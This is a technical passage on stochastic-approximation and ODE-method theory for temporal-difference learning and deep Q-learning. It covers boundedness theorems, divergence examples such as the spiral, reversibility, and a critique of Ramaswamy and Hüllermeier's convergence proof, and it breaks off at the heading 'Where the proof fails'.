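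When the weights have a very large length r at the start of a window, the proof divides all the weights in that window by r and applies the tracking argument to the result. The rescaled weights start with length 1 and track dθ/dt = h(rθ)/r, which is close to the limiting rescaled equation. Every solution of the limiting equation tends to the origin, so there is a time T by which any solution that started with length 1 has length at most ½. The noise's standard deviation grows at most in proportion to the weights, so dividing by r keeps it bounded and the tracking argument still applies. Therefore, whenever the weights are very long at the start of a late window, they are much shorter at the end, and in between they grow by at most a fixed factor.

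Borkar and Meyn point out that the proof requires only the halving, so the limit h∞ doesn't have to exist. They used the theorem to simplify known convergence proofs in reinforcement learning and to prove for the first time that some algorithms for average-cost problems converge when different entries update at different times.

### Boundedness under Markov noise

The original theorem assumes martingale noise. According to Borkar and colleagues, Q-learning with a table meets this assumption, but few other reinforcement learning algorithms do. The early extensions to Markov noise also had demanding conditions. Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar (2018) required the rescaled equation to be stable even if an adversary chose the data at every moment. The usual way to check this for linear TD learning requires every transition to pull the weights inwards, but in practice transitions do so only on average.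 Borkar and colleagues required the data to return quickly from extreme values, and some quantities to have finite eighth moments.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, relax both sets of conditions. Stability of the rescaled equation has to hold only for the average over the data, as in the original theorem. The condition on the noise concerns a few functions g of the data Y, chiefly the update at each fixed θ:

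a(n) × [sum over i up to n of (g(Yᵢ) − long-run mean of g)] → 0

With steps of 1/n, this is the law of large numbers. For larger steps of 1/n^s, with s between ½ and 1, it is enough if the sum grows no faster than √(n log log n), as sums of independent samples do. Liu, Chen and Zhang also give a version for data that do return quickly from extreme values, which needs only second moments. Under either version, the weights stay bounded with probability one and converge to a bounded invariant set of the limiting equation.

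The theorem allows the data to be unbounded, which matters for eligibility traces. These are running records of recently visited features that let a TD error correct earlier predictions as well as the latest one. They can grow without limit when an agent uses them to evaluate one policy with data from another. For linear updates, the theorem also allows the solution to move away from the equilibrium for a while before approaching it, whereas earlier results required the distance to shrink at every moment.

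Boundedness with probability one does not guarantee a bounded mean square. Borkar and colleagues give an example with h(θ) = −θ in which the data come from a queue. The weight converges to 0 with probability one, but if the queue is busy enough, its mean square goes to infinity because a few runs reach enormous values before they settle. An average over many training runs could therefore look very bad even though every run converges.

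Sometimes boundedness is also the most one can hope for. Q-learning that predicts values as weighted sums of fixed features can diverge, but Meyn (2024) showed that it stays bounded with a suitable exploration policy and step sizes. The paper on the Robbins-Siegmund theorem also proves that the weights approach a bounded set at a known rate, though not necessarily a single point.

### Why the theorem stops short of deep networks

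Take a network with L layers of weights, no bias terms, and ReLU activations, which are homogeneous, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output. (This L is not the smoothness constant.) Multiplying every weight by c multiplies the prediction by c^L. The gradient with respect to any one weight leaves that weight out of the product, so it scales as c^(L−1). When c is large the reward is negligible, and the TD error scales as c^L like the predictions in it. Their product, the semi-gradient, therefore scales as c^(2L−1), and

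h(cθ)/c grows as c^(2L−2)

With one layer, the exponent of c in h(cθ)/c is 0 and the theorem applies. With two layers, h(cθ)/c grows as c², and with three as c⁴, so it has no finite limit as c → ∞.

Dividing by c^(2L−1) instead of c would give a finite limit. Borkar and Meyn mention this kind of rescaling, using the gradient of a polynomial as their example, but it requires a separate proof that the rescaled weights stay bounded. That proof is needed because, when updates grow this fast, a stable equation no longer guarantees that the algorithm's weights stay bounded.

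The one-state learner shows this if we replace its weight with a product uv, which is a two-layer network with a single linear unit. Without noise, the TD error is 1 − uv/2, and each update adds a(1 − uv/2)v to u and a(1 − uv/2)u to v. If both weights start at the same value s, they stay equal, and the limiting equation is

ds/dt = s(1 − s²/2)

This equation takes every positive s to √2, where the prediction uv has the correct value of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm overshoots from s = 6 to −4.2 and then settles at −√2, where the prediction is also 2. From s = 7 it goes to −9.5, then 31.8, then about −1,570, and diverges. With the same step size, the learner with one weight converges from any starting point.

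The threshold is √(2 + 4/a), where a is the step size. A smaller step size raises the threshold, to about 63 for a = 0.001, but never removes it. Shrinking the steps during training does not guarantee that the weights stay within the threshold either, because early noise can push them past it while the steps are still large.

### Projection and clipping

Projection is the older remedy. After each update, the algorithm moves the weights back to the nearest point of a fixed bounded region if they have left it. This makes boundedness trivial but changes the equation to

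dθ/dt = h(θ) + ξ(t)

where ξ is a reflection term that acts at the edge of the region. The user has to choose a region that contains the right answer without knowing where it is. If h points outwards at the edge, the weights can come to rest there, at a point that is not an equilibrium of the original equation. Liu, Chen and Zhang remark that analysing the reflection term usually takes strong knowledge of the particular problem.

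Ramaswamy, Bhatnagar and Saxena (2023), in *A Framework for Provably Stable and Consistent Training of Deep Feedforward Networks*, change the network and part of the update instead. They use squashing activations, whose outputs stay within a fixed range. The output layer therefore receives bounded inputs, and predictions grow at most linearly with its weights, however large the other weights become. The gradients for the hidden layers grow at most with the square of the output-layer weights. Controlling the size of the output-layer weights therefore limits how fast the hidden-layer weights can change.

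If a sample's output-layer gradient is longer than a constant λ, the algorithm clips it by scaling it down to length λ. It does not clip the other layers' gradients, because that might worsen the vanishing gradients that squashing activations tend to cause.

The theorem covers deep Q-learning with bounded states and rewards, finitely many actions, initial weights of length at most λ, and the standard shrinking step sizes. According to the theorem, the weights stay bounded with probability one, and the largest length the output layer's weights ever reach has finite moments of every order. If the theorem is correct, it would establish the boundedness that Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier assumed without proof in their analysis of deep Q-learning.

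The proof has a gap, however. It adds up the lengths of all the output-layer updates and applies Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a martingale moves from its starting value. A sum of lengths is not a martingale, because it can only grow. If the clipped gradients keep a length of λ, the sum is λ times the algorithm time, which goes to infinity. In the corresponding step for the hidden layers, the sum diverges in every case. Bounded updates alone do not keep the weights bounded, since a weight whose clipped update always equals λ grows to infinity however small λ is.

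Clipping does guarantee slower growth. The length of the output layer can increase by at most λ per unit of algorithm time, so with step sizes of 1/n it is at most about 15λ after a million updates. The hidden layers can then grow no faster than the cube of algorithm time. This rules out the sudden explosion seen in the two-weight example, but the weights could still drift slowly to infinity.

The experiments are consistent with this weaker guarantee. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained networks on a version of CartPole, a task in which the agent keeps a pole upright by moving a cart left, moving it right or staying put. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each step the pole was within 12 degrees of vertical, for up to 1,000 steps per episode. The networks trained for a million steps with γ = 0.99 and were tested on five episodes every 5,000 steps.

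One network used the common GELU activation, whose output has no upper limit, and learned by plain gradient steps. The other used a truncated GELU, whose output levels off near −1 and 1, and a clipped output layer. Without a target network, the plain network's weights exploded in every run, and it then stopped learning. The clipped network kept learning, and its loss stayed normal.

A target network greatly improved the plain network but made little difference to the clipped one, which did slightly better without it. The clipped network without a target network also did marginally better than the plain network with one. These results come from one small task. The two networks differ in both activation and clipping, so we cannot tell which change prevented the explosions.

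Even if the weights stay bounded, the framework gives little information about where they end up. The convergence argument assumes that the weights approach a limit and shows that the averaged clipped update is zero there, so it does not rule out endless cycling. A zero of the averaged clipped update is also not generally a zero of h, because clipping reduces the influence of rare, large errors. In the earlier example, the reward is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, so its mean is 1. A learner that estimates this mean with every update clipped to a size of at most 1 settles at 0.11 instead.

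## When does the trajectory settle, and when does it circle or diverge?

If we follow the limiting equation directly, we can set aside whether the iterates stay bounded. The equation's trajectories can still settle, circle forever or diverge to infinity. Predicting the values of one fixed policy is the simplest learning task that produces all three. Its target has no max, and its data always come from the same source, so any failure to settle comes from the semi-gradient.

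### The limiting equation of TD learning

Take finitely many states, and let P(x, x′) be the probability that the policy moves from x to x′. V(θ) is the list of predictions, one per state, V⋆ is the list of true values, and R is the list of average rewards. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation V⋆ = R + γPV⋆. The average TD errors are therefore

R + γPV(θ) − V(θ) = −(I − γP)(V(θ) − V⋆)

where I is the identity matrix. To get the averaged update, we multiply each state's TD error by the share of time d(x) that the policy spends there and by the gradient of its prediction, then add up. With D as the diagonal matrix of the shares d(x), the limiting equation is

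dθ/dt = −∇V(θ)ᵀ A (V(θ) − V⋆), where A = D(I − γP)

The matrix ∇V(θ) has one row per state and one column per weight. A depends only on the environment and the policy, and ∇V(θ) depends only on the network. When the values are stored in a table, ∇V is the identity and the equation becomes dV/dt = −A(V − V⋆).

### Why a table and linear features converge

Let e be any list of errors, one per state. Then eᵀAe is the average of

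e(x)² − γ e(x)e(x′)

over states x drawn as the policy visits them and next states x′. The product e(x)e(x′) is at most half of e(x)² + e(x′)². Because x′ comes from the policy's own path, it has the same long-run distribution as x, so e(x′)² has the same average as e(x)². The average product is therefore no larger than the mean squared error, and eᵀAe is at least 1 − γ times the mean squared error. A matrix for which eᵀAe is positive for every nonzero e is positive definite.

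For a table, this means that the squared length of the error is a Lyapunov function, since it changes at a rate of −2eᵀAe. The predictions therefore converge to V⋆ from any starting point.

Linear features work almost as well. Here the predictions are weighted sums of fixed features, V(θ) = Φθ, where Φ holds one row of features per state. The equation becomes

dθ/dt = −ΦᵀAΦ(θ − θ⋆)

for a single equilibrium θ⋆, provided that no feature is a combination of the others. The squared distance to θ⋆ falls at twice the rate eᵀAe, with e = Φ(θ − θ⋆), so every trajectory reaches θ⋆.

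In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) turned this argument into a proof for the algorithm itself. They showed that, with the usual shrinking step sizes, the weights converge with probability one along a single endless run, even with Markov noise. This was the first such result for learners with fewer weights than states.

The limit θ⋆ is usually not the best linear fit to V⋆. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that its root-mean-square error is at most 1/(1−γ) times that of the best fit, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. This factor can be tightened by splitting the error at θ⋆ into two perpendicular parts. One is the best fit's error, which no weighted sum of features can remove, and the other is itself a weighted sum of the features. The second part is at most γ times the whole error, so by Pythagoras' theorem the factor is at most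 1/√(1−γ²), or about 7 at γ = 0.99.

### Two states and the wrong data

The proof relied on x′ having the same distribution as x. When the distributions differ, linear TD learning can fail on a problem with two states. The first state has feature 1 and always leads to the second, which has feature 2. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and θ = 0 represents them perfectly.

If the learner updates only the first state, its prediction is θ and its target is 2γθ, so

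dθ/dt = (2γ − 1)θ

For γ above ½, any nonzero weight grows exponentially. At γ = 0.9 it doubles every 0.87 units of algorithm time. Each update moves the first prediction towards the target, but the two states share a weight, so the same update moves the target 2γ times as far in the same direction. The updates have no noise, and a smaller step size would only slow the growth.

Now let the second state lead back to itself, except that with probability p the episode ends there. An update of the second state adds 4(γ(1−p) − 1)θ to the rate of change, which never pushes the weight away from zero. *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the learner updates both states equally often, the weight converges when γ < 5/(6−4p). For p = 0 this requires γ below about 0.83, and for p of at least ¼ any γ below 1 is enough.

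Data from the policy itself strike a better balance. If every episode starts in the first state, the agent spends on average 1/p steps in the second. Adding up the pushes over an episode gives

−[1 + 2γ + 4(1−γ)/p] θ

which pulls the weight towards zero for every γ and p. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the first state gets 9 per cent of the updates, while the formula that Asadi and colleagues derive tolerates anything up to 31 per cent. So data from another source are not always harmful, and updating only the second state would converge for every γ.

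Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any way of sampling states other than from the policy's long-run distribution, some environment and some linear features make TD learning diverge, at least for a discount factor close enough to 1. In their construction, the next state is always drawn from the long-run distribution, independently of the current state. TD learning then diverges if the feature is slightly larger in the states that the policy visits more often than the learner samples them.

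Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the combination of function approximation, learning from one's own predictions and off-policy data the deadly triad. In off-policy data, states appear with different frequencies than they would under the policy being evaluated. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) shows that off-policy TD(0) with linear features converges when the chain of states is reversible, a property explained below, and γ stays under a limit. The limit is lower when the policy that generated the data differs more from the one being evaluated.

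Adding a second weight can also make the two-state learner converge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) replaced the prediction θ × feature with θ × (feature + u), where u is the second weight. When both states were updated equally often, the original learner diverged. With the extra weight, the predictions at first grew in much the same way, then converged to zero.

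### The spiral

Whether A is positive definite depends only on the data, so with on-policy data it is positive definite for every network. This guarantees convergence for a table, because a table can move its predictions in any direction. A network can move its predictions only in the directions that ∇V(θ) allows, and if the predictions are nonlinear in the weights, these directions change as the weights move.

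Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built an example in which the allowed directions are always bad. Three states form a ring, and at each step the agent either stays put or moves to the next state, each with probability ½, so it spends a third of its time in each state. All rewards are zero. The learner has one weight θ, and its three predictions always sum to zero, so together they define a point in a plane. As θ rises, this point turns around the origin by 0.866 radians per unit of θ, and its distance from the origin grows in proportion to e^(gθ), where g is a small positive number. The possible predictions therefore form a spiral around the origin, which is the correct answer.

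Averaging over next states halves the length of any such point and turns it by 60 degrees in the same sense as the spiral. The TD target, γPV, is thus closer to the centre than V but further round. Relative to the length of V, the step from V to the target has a component of 0.433γ around the centre and a component of 1 − 0.25γ towards it. The spiral's own direction is 0.866 around and g outwards. Multiplying matching components gives

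dθ/dt = (‖V‖²/3) × [0.375γ − g(1 − 0.25γ)]

At γ = 0.9 the bracket is positive whenever g is below 0.44. The learner can move only along the curve, and the direction that best matches the target leads outwards. With g = 0.1 and initial predictions of length 1, both the weight and the predictions reach infinity at about algorithm time 58. With g = 0 the spiral becomes a circle, and the predictions go round it forever. Each lap takes about 64 units of algorithm time if their length is 1. The predictions of a tabular learner on the same three states would spiral inwards to zero.

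The function is smooth and the data come from the policy itself, so neither non-smoothness nor off-policy data explains the divergence. But Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether a neural network could behave this way.

### Why there is no loss to descend

A is not symmetric for the ring. The next state's prediction enters a state's update with weight γ/6, but that state's prediction does not enter the next state's update. For a table, the derivative of the averaged update is −A, so when A is asymmetric, the argument about unequal effects in the first section shows that the averaged update can't be gradient descent on any loss.

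With a network, the asymmetric part of the derivative is −∇Vᵀ(A − Aᵀ)∇V/2, which generally doesn't vanish. It does vanish when there is only one weight, because any continuous function of one variable is the derivative of another function. The spiral learner has one weight, so it does descend a function, but that function falls without limit as the predictions get worse. Descending a loss therefore helps only if the loss is low where the predictions are good.

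### When every move can be undone

A is symmetric when the chain is reversible, meaning that d(x)P(x, x′) = d(x′)P(x′, x) for every pair of states. In the long run, the agent then goes from x to x′ as often as from x′ to x. The machine from the first section is reversible because it has only two states, so every trip from one to the other must be followed by a trip back. That is why its updates followed the gradient of a loss once the states came up as often as the policy visits them.

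Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that TD learning on a reversible chain is exactly gradient descent, for any smooth function of the weights. Up to a factor of ½, the loss is eᵀAe, where e = V(θ) − V⋆. It can be written as the sum of

- γ/2 times the average of (e(x′) − e(x))², the squared error in the difference between successive states
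- 1 − γ times the average of e(x)², the ordinary squared error

The semi-gradient leaves out the effect of an update on the next state's prediction. On a reversible chain, each move from one state to another is matched by an equally frequent move back, and the update on the move back supplies the missing term.

At γ = 0.99, almost all the weight in the loss is on differences in error between states. An error that is the same in every state adds only a hundredth of what it would under ordinary squared error, so the learner corrects the overall level of its predictions slowly. With linear features the o.d.e. converges to the global minimum of the loss, and with a network it usually converges to a local minimum. The trajectory cannot diverge as in the spiral example, because the loss would have to rise.

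Reversibility is a strong assumption. A random walk on a network of two-way streets is reversible, but a game in which the player cannot regain a lost life is not. Reversibility depends on the environment as well as the policy, so the policy alone is generally not enough to check it. Ollivier concludes that the result matters mainly for navigation problems in which the agent picks its next state directly.

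### Networks that can shrink their predictions

TD learning settles with linear features on any chain, and with any network if the chain is reversible. In *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019) looked for guarantees between these two cases, analysing the limiting equation for on-policy data and finitely many states.

Their first result concerns homogeneous networks, such as the L-layer ReLU networks of the previous section. Because predictions scale as c^L with the weights, ∇V(θ)θ = L V(θ), so

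d‖θ‖²/dt = −2L V(θ)ᵀA(V(θ) − V⋆)

Write rms(V) for the root-mean-square of V, weighted by the policy's visits. Positive definiteness makes V(θ)ᵀAV(θ) at least (1−γ) rms(V)². The other term, V(θ)ᵀAV⋆, is the average of prediction times reward and is at most rms(V) rms(R). So the weights get shorter whenever

rms(V) > rms(R)/(1−γ)

This argument doesn't apply to the spiral. A homogeneous network can always scale its predictions down directly, but the spiral can only move almost at right angles to that direction.

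So the predictions keep returning to the region where rms(V) is at most rms(R)/(1−γ), or at least come arbitrarily close to it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound can be as high as 100, which is also the largest value any policy could have. The guarantee is therefore about as good as the one for a learner that always predicts zero, as Brandfonbrener and Bruna point out.

The theorem also doesn't limit how far the predictions may stray between visits. Weights can be large while predictions are small, for instance when one layer is near zero, and the predictions can then grow again. The paper proves a permanent bound on the predictions if large weights always give large predictions, but no network with two or more layers meets that condition, because setting one layer to zero makes the output zero however large the other weights are.

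A second version uses a better baseline than zero. The prediction is a linear part plus a homogeneous network, Φθ₁ + g(θ₂), similar to the skip connections of residual networks. (The printed proof drops a factor of L, but counting the network's weights at 1/L in the squared distance repairs it.) The root-mean-square error then keeps returning to at most 2/(1−γ) times that of the best linear fit, or arbitrarily close to it:

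| | Guarantee at γ = 0.99, relative to the best linear fit | What it applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear features, 1997 bound | 100 times | the limit |
| Linear features, Pythagorean bound | 7 times | the limit |
| Linear part plus network | 200 times | points the trajectory keeps revisiting |

Brandfonbrener and Bruna describe the bounds of 200 and 100 as similar in the worst case. The gap is much wider with the sharper linear bound, but the argument for that bound doesn't carry over to the network, because the network's predictions leave the span of the features. All of these are worst-case bounds, so a network could predict much better than the linear part without violating any of them.

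### Trading reversibility against conditioning

The second main result gives full convergence to V⋆, under a condition that links the network to the environment. By the chain rule, the predictions themselves obey

dV/dt = −K(θ) A (V − V⋆), where K(θ) = ∇V(θ)∇V(θ)ᵀ

The tangent kernel K has an entry for each pair of states, which measures how much a step that raises the prediction for one state also raises the prediction for the other. For a table, K = I. The condition number κ of K is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. When κ is high, the network changes its predictions easily in some directions and barely at all in others.

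The environment's side of the comparison is the reversibility coefficient ρ. Split A into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part N, which turns errors round without shrinking them. Then ρ is the smallest value, over all nonzero vectors v, of

(‖Sv‖² + ‖Av‖²) / ‖Nv‖²

For a reversible chain, N is zero and ρ is infinite. If κ(K(θ)) < ρ at every θ, then eᵀSe, which equals eᵀAe, decreases along every trajectory, and the paper concludes that the predictions converge to V⋆ from any start. This conclusion also requires that K not shrink towards zero along the trajectory. For example, a one-state learner that predicts tanh θ has κ = 1 but can never reach a true value of 2.

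For the three-state ring at γ = 0.9, ρ is 8.9, so the condition leaves some room for a real network. For a similar one-way ring of 100 states, ρ is 2.0 at γ = 0.9 and 1.08 at γ = 0.99. The last value would require the network to behave almost exactly like a table. K must also have full rank, which takes at least as many weights as there are states. The theorem is therefore of little direct use for large problems, but it shows what goes wrong in the spiral, where the rotation is strong and the network can move in only one direction.

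Multi-step returns weaken the rotation. Instead of looking one step ahead, the learner adds up k actual rewards before it uses a prediction, which replaces γP in the equation with (γP)ᵏ. Brandfonbrener and Bruna show that it is then enough to have

√κ < (d_min/d_max) × (1 − γᵏ)/(γλ)ᵏ

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest shares of time spent in a state and λ is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of P. For the three-state ring at γ = 0.9, this allows condition numbers up to 8.8 with k = 3 and up to 492 with k = 5. Any bounded condition number is acceptable once k is large enough. On the 100-state ring with γ = 0.99, however, a condition number of 100 needs returns of about 230 steps. Long returns are also noisier, which the limiting equation does not show.

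The paper tests both ideas by solving the limiting equation for the spiral numerically. In the first test, links running backwards round the ring were added with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.23, and divergence gave way to convergence as the probability rose. This fits the formula above, in which the push along the spiral is proportional to the difference between the forward and backward probabilities. The second test kept the one-way ring but used longer returns, and the learner converged at k = 3. Each extra step turns the target by another 60 degrees, so after three steps it lies directly across the centre and pulls the learner only inward. The spiral violates the theorem's assumptions because its kernel has rank one, so these results suggest that reversibility helps more widely than the proof covers.

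Brandfonbrener and Bruna also generalise the spiral example. If A has a non-real eigenvalue, then some smooth function of the weights makes TD learning diverge from every starting point. That function's kernel can have rank one less than the number of states. Most irreversible chains have such eigenvalues, so any general convergence theorem for networks has to restrict the network, the chain or both.

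### From the equation to the algorithm

All of these 2019 results concern the limiting equation for a fixed policy. They leave out sampling noise, the size of the steps, off-policy data and control, where the policy improves as the values do. Step size matters because the two-weight learner from the previous section, which is a homogeneous network, can diverge from large starting weights even though its limiting equation converges from them.

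*Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (Agazzi and Lu, 2019) does not assume reversibility, but it multiplies the model's output by a factor so large that the weights hardly move and the model stays almost linear, as happens in some very wide networks. The analysis also covers the noisy algorithm with shrinking steps. On the spiral with g = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the learner diverged at the original scale and settled at a local equilibrium when the output was multiplied by 100.

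*TD(0) Learning converges for Polynomial mixing and non-linear functions* (Sridhar and Johansen, 2025) gives convergence rates for Markov data whose correlations fade slowly, using shrinking steps that need no tuning to the problem. The analysis assumes that a fixed point exists. The existence of a fixed point alone cannot guarantee convergence, as a variant of the spiral shows. In this variant, the curve of possible predictions starts at the centre and winds outwards until it becomes a circle. The centre is a stable equilibrium, but a learner that starts far along the curve goes round the circle forever.

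*A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026) treats each TD update of a parametric value function as a random operator and proves convergence for independent samples. Such a theorem also needs conditions that exclude the spiral, because the spiral's average update points outwards even when the samples are independent.

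## What does the method show about deep Q-learning?

Deep Q-learning has two difficulties that don't arise when learning the values of one fixed policy. Its target contains a max over actions, and the agent collects its training data with a policy that changes as the weights change. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier addressed both in an analysis that they posted in 2020, revised in April 2021 and published in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2022.

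Only a conditional version of the main theorem on deep Q-learning holds, because the proof that the weights converge is flawed. As stated, the theorem is that the weights converge to a point where the semi-gradient is zero when averaged over the data distribution that training produces. This helps explain some familiar failures of trained agents.

### What the analysis assumes

The algorithm is basic deep Q-learning, with one update per step from the latest transition and no target network. A later extension adds replay. The network has no bias terms, and each action has its own output layer on top of shared hidden layers.

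| Label | Assumption | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | The step sizes are positive and decreasing, with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares | Learning never stops, but the noise dies out |
| A2 | With probability one, the weights and the states stay bounded | Every update is bounded |
| A3 | The distribution of the next state varies continuously with the current state | The dynamics carry over to limits of the data |
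| A4 | The activation functions are twice continuously differentiable and have bounded outputs | The update varies smoothly with the weights |
| A5 | The reward varies continuously with the state | The update varies continuously with the state |

A3 and A5 are mild. A4 rules out ReLU, but Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier show that outputs need not be bounded, which allows smooth activations such as GELU. A2, the boundedness condition, is by far the strongest assumption.

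Two common assumptions are missing from the list. The data need not have a single long-run distribution, and the agent need not explore.

### An equation driven by the agent's own data

Each update contains two kinds of randomness, the next state x′ and the pair (x, a) from which the agent moved. The proof averages over x′ only. For a single pair, define

h(θ; x, a) = [r(x, a) + γ × average over x′ of max Q(x′, ·; θ) − Q(x, a; θ)] ∇Q(x, a; θ)

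The actual update differs from this by

ψ = γ [max Q(x′, ·; θ) − its average over x′] ∇Q(x, a; θ)

Conditional on the past, ψ has mean zero, and A2 keeps it bounded. Its effect therefore vanishes in the long run, like that of the noise in the tracking theorem, so the proof omits it.

The usual next step would be to average over the pairs (x, a) as well, but that needs a fixed long-run distribution, which a learner with a changing policy may not have. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier instead treat the data as an input to the equation. At each moment t of algorithm time, they define a probability distribution μ(t) over state-action pairs. While update n is in progress, from t(n) to t(n+1), μ(t) puts all its mass on the current pair (x(n), a(n)). Writing h(θ, μ) for the average of h(θ; x, a) over pairs drawn from μ, they get the driven equation

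dθ/dt = h(θ, μ(t))

For example, suppose an agent alternates forever between two states, A and B, and has only one action, so the max has no effect. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving A and 0 on leaving B, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The learner has one weight, θ, and predicts θ in A and 2θ in B. In A the TD error is 1 + 0.5 × 2θ − θ = 1 and the gradient is 1, so the weight changes at rate 1. In B the TD error is 0.5θ − 2θ = −1.5θ and the gradient is 2, so the weight changes at rate −3θ. The driven equation switches between these two rates, using each for as long as the corresponding update lasts.

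The weights track this equation in the sense of the tracking theorem. The proof is easier than for an ordinary limiting equation because the driven equation uses the same samples in the same order as the algorithm. The ψ term therefore disappears, and only the discretisation error remains.

This set-up also avoids the jumps that greedy action selection causes in an ordinary averaged update, because a switch of action affects only μ(t), and h(θ; x, a) remains smooth in θ.

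### What the data look like in the limit

The driven equation describes one particular run, so it isn't enough on its own to determine where training leads. The proof therefore moves the starting time to t(n) and lets n grow. The data, with time measured from t(n), are μⁿ(t) = μ(t(n) + t).

In the alternating example, the switching speeds up as the steps shrink, because later units of algorithm time contain more updates. The pattern resembles black and white stripes that get finer until any patch looks grey, although every point is still black or white.

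The proof therefore uses a notion of convergence based on averages over time. The sequence μⁿ converges to μ^∞ if, for every continuous function f of the state and action, the average of f under μⁿ(t), integrated over time with any reasonable weighting, converges to the same integral for μ^∞. In this sense, every sequence of data processes has a convergent subsequence. The matching solutions of the driven equation also have a subsequence that converges, uniformly on every bounded window, to some trajectory θ^∞. The two limits satisfy

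dθ^∞/dt = h(θ^∞(t), μ^∞(t))

For the alternating agent, μ^∞(t) puts half its mass on A and half on B at every moment. The equation becomes dθ/dt = (1 − 3θ)/2, so θ converges to 1/3 from any starting value.

The limit μ^∞ is an occupation measure, a distribution of visited state-action pairs weighted by algorithm time. Its distribution of states must be stationary for the state process. To see why, take any continuous, bounded function f of the state. The difference between f at the next state and its expected value given the current state-action pair has mean zero, so the running total of these differences, weighted by the step sizes, converges. Consecutive step sizes are nearly equal, so in the limit it makes no difference whether we add up f over the current states or the next ones. The average of f under μ^∞ must therefore be the same now and one transition later. This is true for every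 such f, so one transition leaves the distribution of states unchanged.

The condition allows any mixture of actions, as long as the resulting transitions leave the distribution of states unchanged.

### The theorem and its implications

Theorem 1 states that, under A1 to A5, the limit θ̄ of deep Q-learning and the limiting distribution μ̄ of its data satisfy

h(θ̄, μ̄) = 0

and that the states under μ̄ are stationary. Pairs that have no mass under μ̄ don't enter the condition at all, so the condition puts no limit on how wrong their predictions can be.

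Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier use this to explain why agents often perform well in some test situations and badly in others, even after long training. An agent may visit a region of states without ever trying the action that is best throughout it, perhaps because of poor exploration or unlucky initial weights. Its predictions for that action there may then be far off, so it can't be expected to choose it.

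The smallest example has a single state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 2. The discount factor is 0, so the correct values are also 1 and 2. The agent is greedy, and its initial estimates are 1.5 for the action with reward 1 and 0 for the action with reward 2. It picks the first action, receives 1, and lowers its estimate from 1.5 towards 1. That estimate never falls below 1, so it stays above the other action's estimate of 0, and the agent keeps receiving 1 per step without ever trying the action that would give it 2.

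This outcome meets every condition in the theorem. All the mass of μ̄ is on the worse action, whose estimate converges to its true value, so the averaged semi-gradient is zero. Stationarity holds automatically because there is only one state. Even the average squared Bellman error under μ̄ is zero, so measurements on the training distribution would not reveal the problem. The theorem also allows cases that a greedy agent could not produce, such as estimates of 1 and 5 with all the mass on the first action, because its conditions don't link the actions in μ̄ to the policy. If the agent explored with a fixed probability ε, each action would get at least ε/2 of the updates, and the estimates would converge to 1 and 2.

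The paper also makes the stronger claim that predictions are accurate for pairs that do occur under μ̄, but this doesn't follow. In the alternating example, A and B each get half the data and the weight converges to 1/3. The prediction for B is 2/3, which is correct, but the prediction for A is 1/3 and its true value is 4/3. One weight can't fit both states. A larger network would have more capacity, but the theorem contains nothing about network size or quality of fit.

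Allowing for several stationary distributions matters in environments with irreversible choices. For example, an agent might start in a hall and leave through one of two one-way doors, each leading to a separate wing of a building. Each wing has its own stationary distribution, and every mixture of the two is also stationary. A single endless run ends up in one wing. The network learns about that wing, and its predictions for the other are whatever the early updates left. Two runs of the same program could therefore produce agents that are competent in different wings. Theories that assume a single long-run distribution do not cover this case.

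Since developers usually train such agents in a simulator, Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier suggest estimating μ̄ from the training data and using the estimate to find situations that need more training. This is sensible and doesn't depend on the disputed parts of the proof.

### Adding experience replay

Replay changes the definition of μ(t) but not the driven equation. If each update uses a minibatch of 32 stored transitions, μ(t) puts a mass of 1/32 on each of the 32 pairs. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier conclude that the same theorem holds, and that the limiting distribution depends on the minibatches and is richer than the one without replay.

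For a buffer of fixed size with uniform sampling, the second part of this conclusion looks doubtful. Each transition stays in the buffer for a fixed number of updates and, on average, gets the same total weight as every other transition. As the step sizes shrink, the time it spends in the buffer, measured in the limiting equation's time, goes to zero. The distribution of replayed pairs, averaged over any window, is then the same as the distribution of visited pairs. Replay can still influence which limit a run reaches, because it changes early training, but it doesn't add new kinds of limit.

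Replay has a lasting effect when the buffer covers a substantial amount of algorithm time. With a constant step size of 0.0001, a buffer of a million transitions covers 100 units, so the learner trains on data from many past policies. A buffer that keeps everything has a similar effect even with steps of 1/n, because at any moment about 37 per cent of its contents are more than one unit of algorithm time old.

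The paper's proof also needs more care with replay. A stored transition has already happened, so its next state is no longer random when the learner uses it, and the noise term ψ no longer has mean zero given the past. *3DPG* (Redder, Ramaswamy and Karl, 2022), a paper on several agents that learn together over an unreliable network, treats the stationarity part of the argument more carefully. It groups all the updates that use the same transition and gives that transition their total step size, so each random outcome enters the sum only once.

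With steps of 1/n^s, the argument requires that the age of the oldest stored sample eventually be smaller than any given fraction of n^s. The policy then barely changes between when the agent records a transition and when it learns from it. A buffer that keeps everything breaks this condition. The grouping also works only if the choice of samples does not depend on their outcomes, as in uniform sampling. Prioritised replay draws transitions with large TD errors more often, so it over-represents surprising outcomes, and the states it replays need not be stationary.

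### Where the proof fails

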